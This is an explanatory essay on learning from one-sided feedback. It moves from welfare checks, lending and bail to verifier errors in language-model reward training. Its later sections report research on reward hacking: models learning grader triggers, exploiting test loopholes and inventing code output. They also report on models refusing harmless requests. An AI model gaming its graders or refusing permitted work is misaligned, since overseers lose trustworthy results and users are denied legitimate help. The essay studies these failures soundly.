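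In its results for 2025, CNAF highlights €508.8 million of detected fraud, 13 percent more than in 2024. Detected fraud can rise because inspectors get better at finding it or because there is more of it to find. The agency's yearly random checks are a better basis for judging its work because they can measure overpayment and underpayment across all the households it pays, though not how many eligible people never claim.

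The reform most likely to reduce both errors is the pre-filled income declaration, which CNAF extended nationwide in March 2025. It covers 6.4 million people on the minimum income or *prime d'activité*, and a year later claimants were accepting 96 percent of the declarations unchanged. Thomas Desmoulins, who helps run the agency's anti-fraud work, expects inspections to produce smaller totals in 2026 and 2027 because there will be fewer mistakes to find, and he calls this a good thing. An agency judged by the sums its inspectors recover would have had a reason to resist the reform.

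## Learning when rejected cases never return an answer

CNAF trained its risk model on 12,000 households picked at random. Most organisations instead learn from the outcomes of their own past decisions. A lender, for example, gets one-sided feedback because it finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether those it refused would have. Lending to people who default and refusing people who would have repaid both reduce its profit, but it can still refuse too many people because it has no data on the good customers it turned away.

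*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes how missing outcomes make predictive models hard to test. A label is the recorded outcome that a model should predict. Labels are selective when they exist only for cases that earlier decision-makers accepted. For example, if a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have turned up in court if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that past bail decisions therefore censor the outcomes that courts' risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict.

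Employers and colleges have the same problem, since they see only how the people they accept perform. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, explain how this differs from the usual problem of learning by trial and error. A lender that approves a loan learns whether approval was right, and so whether refusal would have been, but one that refuses learns neither and still bears the cost of a mistake.

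### Why underestimates last

Suppose a lender wants to serve any group in which at least half of borrowers repay. It tries out each new group by lending to five members. In one group, the true repayment rate is 60 percent, so the lender should accept it. But five loans are a small sample, and the chance of seeing two or fewer repayments is

0.4⁵ + 5 · 0.6 · 0.4⁴ + 10 · 0.6² · 0.4³ = 0.317.

About 32 percent of such lenders will conclude that the group falls below the bar and stop lending to it. They get no more data on the group, so they never discover the mistake.

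In another group, the true repayment rate is 40 percent. By symmetry, 32 percent of lenders see three or more repayments and wrongly accept this group. But these lenders keep lending, so the share of loans repaid drifts down towards 40 percent. If they check the record after every loan and stop once the share falls below half, all of them eventually stop, after an average of 13 more loans.

Frequent checking has a drawback for the better group. Some lenders who rightly accepted it will later hit a run of defaults that takes the share of loans repaid below half, and they too will stop lending to it for good.

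| True repayment rate | Lenders who are wrong after five loans | Lenders who are wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% refuse the group | 53% refuse the group |
| 40% | 32% accept the group | None |

By chance, the lender overestimates groups as often as it underestimates them, but it corrects only the overestimates. This does the most damage to groups near the bar. A group that repays 90 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of making two or fewer repayments in five. Making 25 trial loans instead of five reduces the chance of wrongly refusing the 60 percent group at the first check to 15 percent, but the lender then also makes 25 loans to every bad group.

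### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. They show that anyone who learns by repeating what worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and novel options, so an organisation can look afraid of risk when it has only learned from experience. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but the learner then stays longer with options that really are bad, as with the 25-loan trial.

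A bad impression does not always lead to complete avoidance. A firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when it cannot fill its posts. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if a bad start only makes the later sample smaller. Suppose a learner takes k observations with average x̄₁, then n more, where n is larger when x̄₁ is higher. If the true mean is u, the expected average of all the observations is

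u + Cov(x̄₁, w), with w = k / (k + n).

Here w is the weight of the first impression in the final average. After a good first impression, n is large and w is small, so the covariance is negative and the learner underestimates on average.

In Denrell's example, observations vary around a true mean of zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two observations, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, it is −2/3. An unlucky start therefore has four times as much weight in the final average as a lucky one. Across all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of learners end up below the true value. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the observations.

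The bias reverses if the learner takes more observations after a bad start. A school inspector who returns most often to the schools that did badly will tend to overrate schools. In both cases the bias fades as observations accumulate, so a firm that keeps hiring a few graduates from the second university will eventually judge them correctly, unlike the lender that stops lending completely.

Taking the sample size into account does not fully solve the problem. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how good the options are, and gives small samples less weight. Denrell proves that such learners have no bias on average. If they could expect more data to lower their estimate, they should have lowered it already. But when the prior and the observations both follow normal distributions, more than half of the learners end up with an estimate below the prior mean.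 With the same sampling rule as before and a prior variance of 1, the share is 53.4 percent when the observation variance is 1 and 57.7 percent when it is 5. Low estimates stay close to the prior mean because they rest on few observations. High estimates rest on many and can move further from it, so a minority of strongly optimistic learners balances the slightly pessimistic majority.

Denrell describes this as most Bayesian learners underestimating, but they underestimate relative to the average option, not the particular option each of them tried, so the result is weaker than the one for simple averages. It still matters to a lender whose bar is at the prior mean, because the lender will refuse more than half of the groups when only half deserve refusal. *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) reaches the related conclusion that learners who process information perfectly, and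 know how their sample arose, can still make systematic errors if they choose what to sample partly for its rewards. A lender that understands the hot stove effect may still decide that further loans to an unpromising group cost more than the information is worth. The applicants it refuses would gain from the loans and might disagree, but they have no say in the decision.

### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced the standard mathematical model. Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner either tastes each one or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

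Two examples based on *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) show how much it matters which outcomes a lender sees. Suppose a lender knows that applicants from exactly one of a vast number of occupations will default and all others will repay. It can lend to everyone until the first default, which identifies the bad occupation, so it makes at most one mistake. Now suppose that only applicants from one occupation will repay. If the lender could see what refused applicants would have done, it could refuse everyone until it saw the good occupation, again making at most one mistake. But if it sees outcomes only for the loans it makes, it learns nothing by refusing everyone, and it may turn away applicants from the good occupation every day.

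To avoid this, the learner has to taste some apples that it expects to be rotten. Helmbold and colleagues convert an ordinary learning algorithm into an apple taster by randomly accepting some of the cases it would reject. As Raman and colleagues state the guarantee, the expected number of mistakes over T apples is at most

M₊ + 2√(T · M₋),

where M₊ and M₋ are the most wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections that the original algorithm would make if it saw every answer.

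The square root comes from a trade-off between wasted tastings and repeated wrongful rejections. If the learner tastes each apple it would otherwise discard with probability ε, it wastes at most about εT tastings. Each of the M₋ wrongful rejections recurs about 1/ε times before a tasting reveals it, which adds M₋/ε mistakes. The sum εT + M₋/ε is smallest at ε = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T · M₋). With 10,000 apples and M₊ = M₋ = 5, the guarantee is at most about 452 mistakes, compared with 10 under full feedback. A matching lower bound shows that for some problems no learner can avoid growth of this order.

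The guarantee assumes that some rule available to the learner is right about every apple, but real data are noisier. Raman and colleagues prove that when no rule is perfect, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule grows at nearly the same rate under one-sided feedback as under full feedback. In the long run, a learner that explores well therefore makes few extra mistakes because of one-sided feedback, compared with those that noise causes anyway. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2025) finds that randomising reduces mistakes in this setting. On hard problems where the best rule makes k mistakes over T cases, a learner that randomises makes on the order of k + √T mistakes, and one that does not makes on the order of √(k · T). For k = 100 and a million cases, these are 1,100 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

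Wrongful acceptances can also take time to detect. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) applies the model to an AI system that decides which facts about a user to store. The system never gets feedback on the facts it skips, and a stored fact produces a positive signal only when it proves useful, perhaps much later. Until then, the system cannot distinguish a useless fact from one that will prove useful later.

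### When greedy learning fails

Many deployed models accept every case they predict to be above a cutoff and are then refitted to the outcomes of the accepted cases, with no deliberate exploration. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, call this greedy learning and prove that it can fail permanently, even after starting with a random sample. In their construction, a tenth of cases share no features with the rest and have a true value just above the cutoff. There is a fixed chance that noise in the starting sample makes the model underestimate these cases. It then rejects all of them and gets no data that could change its prediction, so the expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of cases. The proof applies only to a group close to the cutoff, however, so each mistake is small.

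They also compared greedy learning with a method that adds a bonus to each prediction, with larger bonuses for cases unlike those the model has seen. For each of ten public datasets, an initial model learned from 5 percent of the data, and the remaining cases arrived in sequence. The loss for each wrong decision was the distance between the case's estimated true value and the cutoff. These are some of the total losses when half of the cases lay below the cutoff.

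| Dataset | Linear model, greedy | Linear model, with bonus | Logistic model, greedy | Logistic model, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 47.0 | 14.9 | 61.0 | 34.9 |
| German credit | 14.7 | 9.6 | 35.7 | 20.3 |
| Adult income | 239.5 | 144.9 | 43.5 | 42.6 |
| Bank marketing | 164.2 | 74.6 | 23.2 | 23.2 |

Across two cutoffs, greedy learning did worse than the bonus method in all 20 comparisons with linear models and in 17 of 20 with logistic models, with the other three practically tied. The comparison somewhat favours the bonus method, because Jiang and colleagues tuned its strength for each dataset, while greedy learning has nothing to tune. They also cite Sculley's earlier study of spam filtering, in which a simple greedy strategy beat the random acceptances of Helmbold and colleagues. The size of the risk from greedy learning therefore depends on the data.

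One reason it often does well is that outcomes from accepted cases can improve predictions for rejected cases with similar features. Suppose a lender predicts repayment from income and existing debt, and wrongly refuses a group of taxi drivers. Loans to shopkeepers with similar incomes and debts will gradually correct the estimate for taxi drivers, if income and debt predict repayment in the same way for both groups. The spam result may have a similar explanation, since many words appear in both blocked and delivered messages. In the five-loan example and in Jiang and colleagues' proof, the outcomes of accepted cases provide no information about rejected ones.

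The bias also disappears if another source supplies the missing outcomes. For example, a credit bureau may record whether a refused applicant repaid a loan from another bank. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between decision-makers in a method they call contraction. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are on record. A model picks the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and researchers compare the outcomes of the model's decisions with those of the stricter judge's. This works even if judges saw things that the data do not record, but it cannot test the model on defendants the lenient judge detained.

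### Retraining and testing on accepted cases

Retraining does not necessarily correct a model trained only on the applicants it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay. Nine-tenths of them are type A and the rest are type B. The model has one parameter, θ, which is zero or positive. It scores type B at θ and type A at −θ, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. With data on everyone, training sets θ to zero and the lender accepts all applicants. But if the lender starts with any positive θ, it lends only to type B. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. The model then predicts default for type A applicants with as much confidence as it can express, although the lender has never lent to any of them.

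The model is artificially rigid because it cannot represent both types as good risks. Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. They compared retraining only on accepted applicants with a method that allowed for a range of possible outcomes among the refused. The second method produced a model closer to the one that full data would have produced. Reusing data from earlier rounds hardly helped, probably because earlier versions of the model had refused much the same people.

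The method's error shrinks when applicants with similar features have similar chances of repaying, and when earlier models accepted a wider range of people. But if the lender applies a strict cutoff, it cannot learn from accepted cases alone how quickly the chance of repayment changes between kinds of applicant. The assumption that the link between features and repayment carries over to rejected applicants therefore needs evidence from outside the accepted group. In one experiment, that evidence came from a small number of applicants accepted at random.

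Measures of fairness can fail completely when they are computed only on accepted applicants. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires a lender to accept the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group. Suppose it accepts 90 of 100 creditworthy applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, a gap of 60 percentage points. If only accepted applicants are counted, the rate is 100 percent in both groups, because every creditworthy person in the count was accepted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that the gap measured this way is always zero, whatever the true gap.

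Filling in missing outcomes with a model's predictions can bring the bias back. Suppose the lender compares the share of creditworthy people in two groups. If it rejects 70 percent of one group and its model underestimates their repayment rate by 20 percentage points, its estimate for the whole group is 0.7 × 20 = 14 points too low. A lender that trains its model to reduce the measured gap may reduce only this kind of error and leave the true gap unchanged, or even widen it.

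D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it would replace. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which such data are enough to determine performance. Among cases with the same recorded features, whether the outcome is missing must not depend on what that outcome would have been, and every kind of case must have had some chance of acceptance. A judge who notices a defendant's manner in court can violate the first condition, and a lender with a strict cutoff violates the second. Reweighting the accepted cases to resemble the rejected ones requires the same conditions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*,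 argue that standard corrections like this often fail even when the data record everything decision-makers saw.

If doctors withdraw life support from a patient they expect not to recover, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological prognosis, evaluates models on such patients separately, using experts' guesses about what would have happened. These guesses provide some evidence where the records have none. But if the experts learned from similar patients, they may be too pessimistic for the same reason as the original doctors.

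## Automated graders in the training of language models

A language model in reward training gets a score for every answer it writes, so its feedback is not one-sided in the way a lender's is. But the score comes from a verifier, which can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones.

In one widely used method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question and the verifier gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer,

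A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group,

and makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing answer gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If one of the two passing answers is wrong, it still gets +1.73. This accepted error corresponds to an inclusion error in a welfare programme. If one of the six failing answers is correct, it gets −0.58 like the rest, and this rejected correct case corresponds to an exclusion error. When a verifier rejects the only correct answer in a group, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

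### Which way the checks err

For mathematics, the verifier is usually a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key. It may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, so its errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99 percent of the mathematics answers that such checkers accept are correct, but on average the checkers reject 7 to 14 percent of correct answers. On general science questions they reject 42 to 65 percent of correct answers. The rejection rate also depends heavily on the checker's settings. In one audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

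In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and kept 226,000 answers that were in the required format but that a popular checker had rejected. Two other language models marked these answers again, and both judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5 percent, to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on only one. The checker most often rejected correct answers because they contained ordinary words or differed from the answer key in formatting or notation, such as giving an interval where the key had an inequality.

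Of the checker's rejections, 38.5 percent were wrong. The paper's abstract misreports this as over 38 percent of all the model's responses, and people often confuse denominators in the same way with CAPER. The model wrote about a million answers, so wrongful rejections were roughly 9 percent of the total. If nearly all the answers that passed were correct, the checker rejected about a tenth of the correct ones.

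Wrongful rejections do the most harm early in training, when correct answers are rare. In one of the *TinyV* training runs, the checker rejected every answer to 50 percent of questions, and the re-marking lowered that share to 35 percent. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with the original checker averaged 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a small language model corrected its wrongful rejections. Developers also tend to leave hard-to-check problems out of training, and a model trained only on easily checked questions did poorly on the others.

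Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output, err by passing incorrect programs. When researchers gave the HumanEval programming benchmark 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 29 percent.

The errors a check makes depend on who or what wrote it, as well as on its type. When a language model wrote extra tests to repair weak test sets, 62 percent of its tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Language models that grade answers usually err towards accepting them. One that graded a mathematics benchmark passed 34 percent of wrong answers and failed 16 percent of correct ones. But a reward model for mathematics passed only 2 percent of wrong answers and failed 39 percent of correct ones.

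### Checks that can only find faults

Xu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *TinyV*, measure how one-sided a check is with three probabilities:

q_neg = P(wrong | rejected), q_pos = P(wrong | accepted), r_neg = P(rejected | wrong).

They call a check one-sided if q_neg is high but q_pos is well above zero. A rejection by such a check is good evidence that an answer is wrong, but an acceptance is poor evidence that it is right. These are their results for the language model Qwen3-8B before reward training.

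| Task set | Check | q_neg | q_pos | r_neg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% | 19.7% | 91.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 100% | 25.9% | 88.0% |
| TACO | Public tests | 100% | 66.8% | 82.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and rule checks | 100% | 77.5% | 56.2% |
| OlympiadBench | The model looks for its own mistakes | 97.4% | 44.4% | 8.8% |

Of the programs that pass public tests, 20 to 67 percent are wrong. The team assumes that these tests never reject a correct program, because it treats them as checking only what any correct program must do. A defective test would break that assumption. A rule-based mathematics checker errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. At most about 1 percent of the answers it accepts are wrong, but 38.5 percent of the answers it rejected in the *TinyV* audit were correct.

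A check can catch a larger share of wrong answers and still have a higher error rate among the answers it accepts. On ZebraLogic, the same check caught 35 percent of the wrong answers from Qwen3-4B and 56 percent of those from the larger Qwen3-8B, but the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 73 to 77.5 percent. The figures imply that this happened because the larger model gave fewer correct answers to begin with, about 11 percent compared with 19 percent for the smaller one. Because acceptances are so unreliable, Xu and colleagues propose training on rejections alone.

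### Why random errors mostly slow learning

A verifier's errors are random if its chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. The factor J, one minus the sum of the two error rates, is then the average reward gap between a correct answer and a wrong one. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, J equals r_neg.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what J does to training under GRPO. If p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then in their simplified model

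dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. The average reward gap supplies J, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation supplies σ(p). The last factor is small when nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are right, since there is then little to compare.

Everything on the right-hand side of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, the model drifts. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Their experiments on Python programming showed the same reversal at J = 0.

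Reaching that outcome can take a long time, though. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the trained model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 under a clean verifier. The formula may explain why wrongful acceptances lowered the score more. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's answers are correct. If a verifier rejects 70 percent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, J is 0.3 and σ is 0.24, so J/σ is 1.26. If it accepts 70 percent of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, J is still 0.3 but σ is 0.43, so J/σ is 0.70. Learning is therefore almost twice as fast with wrongful rejections. The order reverses if 80 percent of the model's answers are correct.

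Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of its questions. Its score still peaked at 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without the reversals. On a reversed question J is −1, so training there pushes towards wrong answers. But what the model learns on one question affects how it answers others, and the 60 percent of questions with correct rewards outweighed the rest. With half the questions reversed, J averages zero across all questions, and training failed.

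This result is weaker evidence than it looks that noise is harmless. Lv and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for typical reasoning phrases without checking its answers, and the model still peaked at 70.2 percent. They conclude that training mostly drew out abilities the model already had. Llama-3.1-8B, from another model family, tolerated much less noise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar difference. Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost all the answer keys in their training data were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems.

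The test questions may also have been in the models' original training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that methods using noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 did not carry over to Llama or OLMo, another model family. Gupta and Joshi report that it also found that a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 could complete 55 percent of the questions in the same test after seeing the first 60 percent of each, while Llama could complete 4 percent. If a model has memorized the test, it may need little more than a prompt to use that knowledge. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

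### Errors a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* generates new sums with decimals to avoid using questions the models might remember. The researchers built specific faults into an otherwise perfect verifier, trained models with it, and measured how often the models' answers were actually correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
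|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing the word "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A grader that passed half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen model's score by about three points. The model ended up far worse than before training when the grader passed wrong answers only if they contained "python", even though such a fault can affect very few answers at the start.

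A grader fault with a specific trigger rewards the same habit every time, whereas random mistakes reward different wrong answers and leave the model no habit to learn. When the model happens to use the trigger, its answers pass, so training makes the trigger more common. Soon nearly every answer passes, and the model stops learning because the rewards in each group are all the same.

Whether the model stalls or collapses depends on what else it writes when it uses the trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* measures this with a "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. Answers with the polite word still contained normal working, so the model kept much of its skill. With "python", the model began to write code that it could not run, and then made up the output. In runs with 51 different three-word triggers, common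 triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones usually disappeared. An instruction-trained model that never wrote "python" learned almost normally. When the verifier rewarded the word only half the time, the base models stopped exploiting it, presumably because a correct answer earned more reward.

J does not capture this because it averages over all answers, and the mix of answers changes during training. The verifier that passed near misses on only one side of the true value led to worse results than one that passed them on both sides, even though its initial error rate was lower.

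Systematic wrongful rejections did much less damage. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and, after a delay, went on improving. A model can get around a rejection rule if another form of correct answer passes, but not if the verifier rejects every correct answer in a subject.

### Do models exploit ordinary faults?

The researchers planted these triggers, and real tests may have faults that are harder to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 100 per task. In the main experiment, the original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two versions of the model ended 0.2 points apart on new tasks. The share of accepted errors did not grow over 400 training steps. In a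 review of 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the larger set, about 48 percent were wrong. The other failures came from problems with the larger set of tests or the task.

The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and untrained models already produced them. A mistake that passes the tests for one task doesn't provide a general way to pass the tests for another, so training may have had no habit to strengthen. The result is reassuring about models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained briefly on short tasks, but Zhang makes no claims beyond that scale.

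When a general exploit exists, a model can learn it during training and soon use it widely. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, ran 325 training runs on programming tasks whose checks had a known loophole, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the answers used it. Models that used the loophole more often at the start did not always reach this point sooner. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the number of answers per question and the order of the questions. Ordering them from easy to hard made the exploitation worse.

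Deng and colleagues then fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict when a larger one would reach the halfway point under new settings. Its median prediction was off by 11 percent, compared with 24 percent for an estimate from five real runs. This required a detector for the loophole, so the method cannot be used to predict an exploit that nobody has identified.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

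Moya and colleagues derive the exact point at which training begins to do harm. As in their proof about training logs, the verifier never rejects a correct answer, which suits unit tests better than mathematics checkers. The average reward, now written p, is again p_G + p_H, the probability of a correct answer plus that of an accepted error. If q = p_H / p is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then

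p_G = p(1 − q).

Taking the rate of change of both sides gives

dp_G/dt = (1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt.

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. The second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong. Correctness falls exactly when the loss is larger:

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

For example, suppose that the acceptance rate rises from 60 to 66 percent while the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 50 to 40 percent. Answers that are both accepted and correct then fall from 30 to 26.4 percent of the total, but the reward reflects only the rise in acceptance.

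In the mathematical model, training always moves in the direction that raises the reward fastest. The reward therefore never falls, and it rises whenever correctness falls.

A second result says when the wrong share q grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which to change the network's parameters to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. Then q grows exactly when

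(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. It can also be negative, in which case it reduces the spread of accepted errors. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so accepted errors can contribute to their own spread.

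The simplest case has one question, three possible answers (one of each kind) and a separate parameter for each answer. The condition then reduces to p_H > p_G, so accepted errors gain on correct answers if they are already more common. Qwen3-4B's results on TACO meet this condition, with about 62 correct programs and 113 accepted errors in every 1,000. Yet J is 0.88, a value at which Rad and colleagues' formula would predict steady learning. The predictions differ because the errors of Rad and colleagues' verifier are random each time it checks an answer, whereas here the same wrong answer always passes. Real networks share parameters across many questions, so neither calculation is a forecast for TACO.

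Moya and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulation. When 10 percent of accepted answers were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both improved. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout.

They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a string of digits according to given rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but errors before them, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reward training, they fitted the model to examples that were 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40 percent answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

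About 98 percent of the accepted answers were wrong, although the model could learn the task. When the researchers added a correction based on audits of accepted answers, correctness exceeded 95 percent. The exploit was unusually easy in this experiment because the prompt supplied the wrong answer and the model had already practised copying it. The experiment shows that the collapse can happen under ordinary training, but not how often it happens elsewhere.

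### Where the welfare comparison holds

Under both a leakage score and a weak unit test, a good result and a certain kind of bad one score the same, so the optimizer produces more of the bad kind if that is easier. A welfare office scored on leakage excludes eligible people, whereas a model trained on weak tests produces incorrect code that passes, which is the counterpart of leakage. A strict mathematics checker rejects correct answers, much as the welfare office excludes eligible people.

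The errors also go unseen for different reasons. A refusal removes an eligible family from the payment records, but a training run can keep every answer, so *TinyV* could re-mark 226,000 rejected answers without having to trace anyone. Wrong answers that the grader accepted are also in the log, but they are marked as correct. The grader's own marking hides these errors, and Moya and colleagues proved that more logging from the same grader cannot expose them.

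The roles also differ. A welfare office both makes the decisions and responds to the score, whereas in training the verifier makes the decisions and the model adapts to them, rather like an applicant who can apply thousands of times and learn which claims succeed. An office that audits its payments can usually assume that next month's applicants will resemble this month's, but a verifier's error rate can change because the model has changed. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's.

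## Refusals, guesses and hidden failures under human judgement

A program can run a unit test, but it cannot settle whether a model was right to refuse a request or described its work honestly. Developers leave such questions to people, or to a second model that imitates people's judgements. These judges overlook some errors, which may explain why language models refuse harmless requests and hide failures. Guessing, where a model makes up an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, has a related cause but a different remedy.

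### Refusing harmless requests

Newspapers can print a chatbot's explanation of how to build a weapon, but if the chatbot refuses to help a chemistry student, probably only the student will notice. A developer that fears scandal is therefore much like a welfare official who fears being blamed for undeserved payments.

The resemblance is only partial because the student, unlike an eligible family that has never heard of a benefit, knows about the refusal and can complain, rephrase the question or switch to a competitor. The developer usually has a log of the request too, but lacks a judgement on whether the refusal was right. It can get one fairly easily by testing the model on requests already known to be harmless.

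Researchers began building public tests of this kind in 2023. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2 flatly refused 38 percent of them. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. On this test, models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

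*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts (5,914 of them harmless) from ten public test sets and found that they scored close to the maximum on the older over-refusal sets. Refusals fell after researchers began measuring them, but measurement may not have been the main cause. Models also became better at reading context in those years, and developers may have trained them on the public prompts.

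Models that take spoken input still often refuse harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 percent of requests that only seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4 percent. Every model refused less on average when the researchers also described the background in writing. Some needless refusals therefore happen because a model misses the context, regardless of what its developer rewards.

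Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives figures for both kinds of error in its system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The first number in each cell is for the model alone, and the second is for the model in Anthropic's consumer app, where it also receives standing instructions on how to behave.

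| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0%, 0.34% | 5.33%, 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09%, 0.47% | 3.66%, 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59%, 1.54% | 3.33%, 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01%, 0.59% | 3.06%, 0.46% |

Without instructions, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests but gave the most unsafe answers. Many of those answers discouraged drug use but included practical detail, and Anthropic deliberately grades such answers strictly. The app's instructions prevent 486 unsafe answers per 10,000 harmful requests and cause 34 refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. If the two errors were equally bad, the instructions would be worthwhile when more than 6.5 percent of sensitive requests were harmful. If an unsafe answer were ten times as bad as a refusal, that threshold would fall to 0.7 percent.

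The two errors do not always trade off. Sonnet 5 did worse than Fable 5 on both, with and without the instructions. Similarly, a badly designed means test can exclude more poor people and pay more rich ones than a well-designed one.

### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a correct refusal

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this approach was fragile. The older model o3 gave detailed figures for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request looked like an engineering problem, but refused when a slightly blunter prompt asked for the same information.

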